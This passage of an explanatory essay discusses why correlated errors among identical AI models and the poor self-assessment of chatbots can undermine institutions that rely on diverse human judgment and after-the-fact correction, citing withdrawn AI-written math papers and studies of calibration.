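or about 90% of the time. Real doctors went to similar schools, so the gain is usually smaller. Three copies of one AI model that make the same mistakes would be right only 80% of the time, and if hospitals everywhere used that model, they would all make the same mistakes at once. Institutions that work for people may therefore work less well for AI systems unless someone makes sure that the systems differ.

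Institutions can also correct mistakes after the event, if the mistakes do no lasting harm in the meantime. OpenAI's release of mathematical results has rules for revising papers, and the company withdrew the three faulty manuscripts before many people could have built on them. Computational Complexity predicts that people will eventually read the AI-written proofs, repair them where necessary and write clearer versions, though each step "will take time". That delay is acceptable for a theorem, but not for a driverless car at a traffic light that has gone dark.

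The human example also doesn't show that people can be reliable without any self-assessment. People's judgments of themselves are poor but not useless. In Cash and colleagues' experiments, people, unlike the chatbots, partly corrected their estimates after a task. Many institutions depend on this modest ability, because someone has to recognize an unusual case before asking for help, as Johnson and colleagues' cardiologist did. A hospital can require a second opinion on every cancer diagnosis, whether or not the doctor has doubts, but it can't write a similar rule for a disease that nobody has described. The first doctor to see a patient with that disease has to notice that something doesn't fit.
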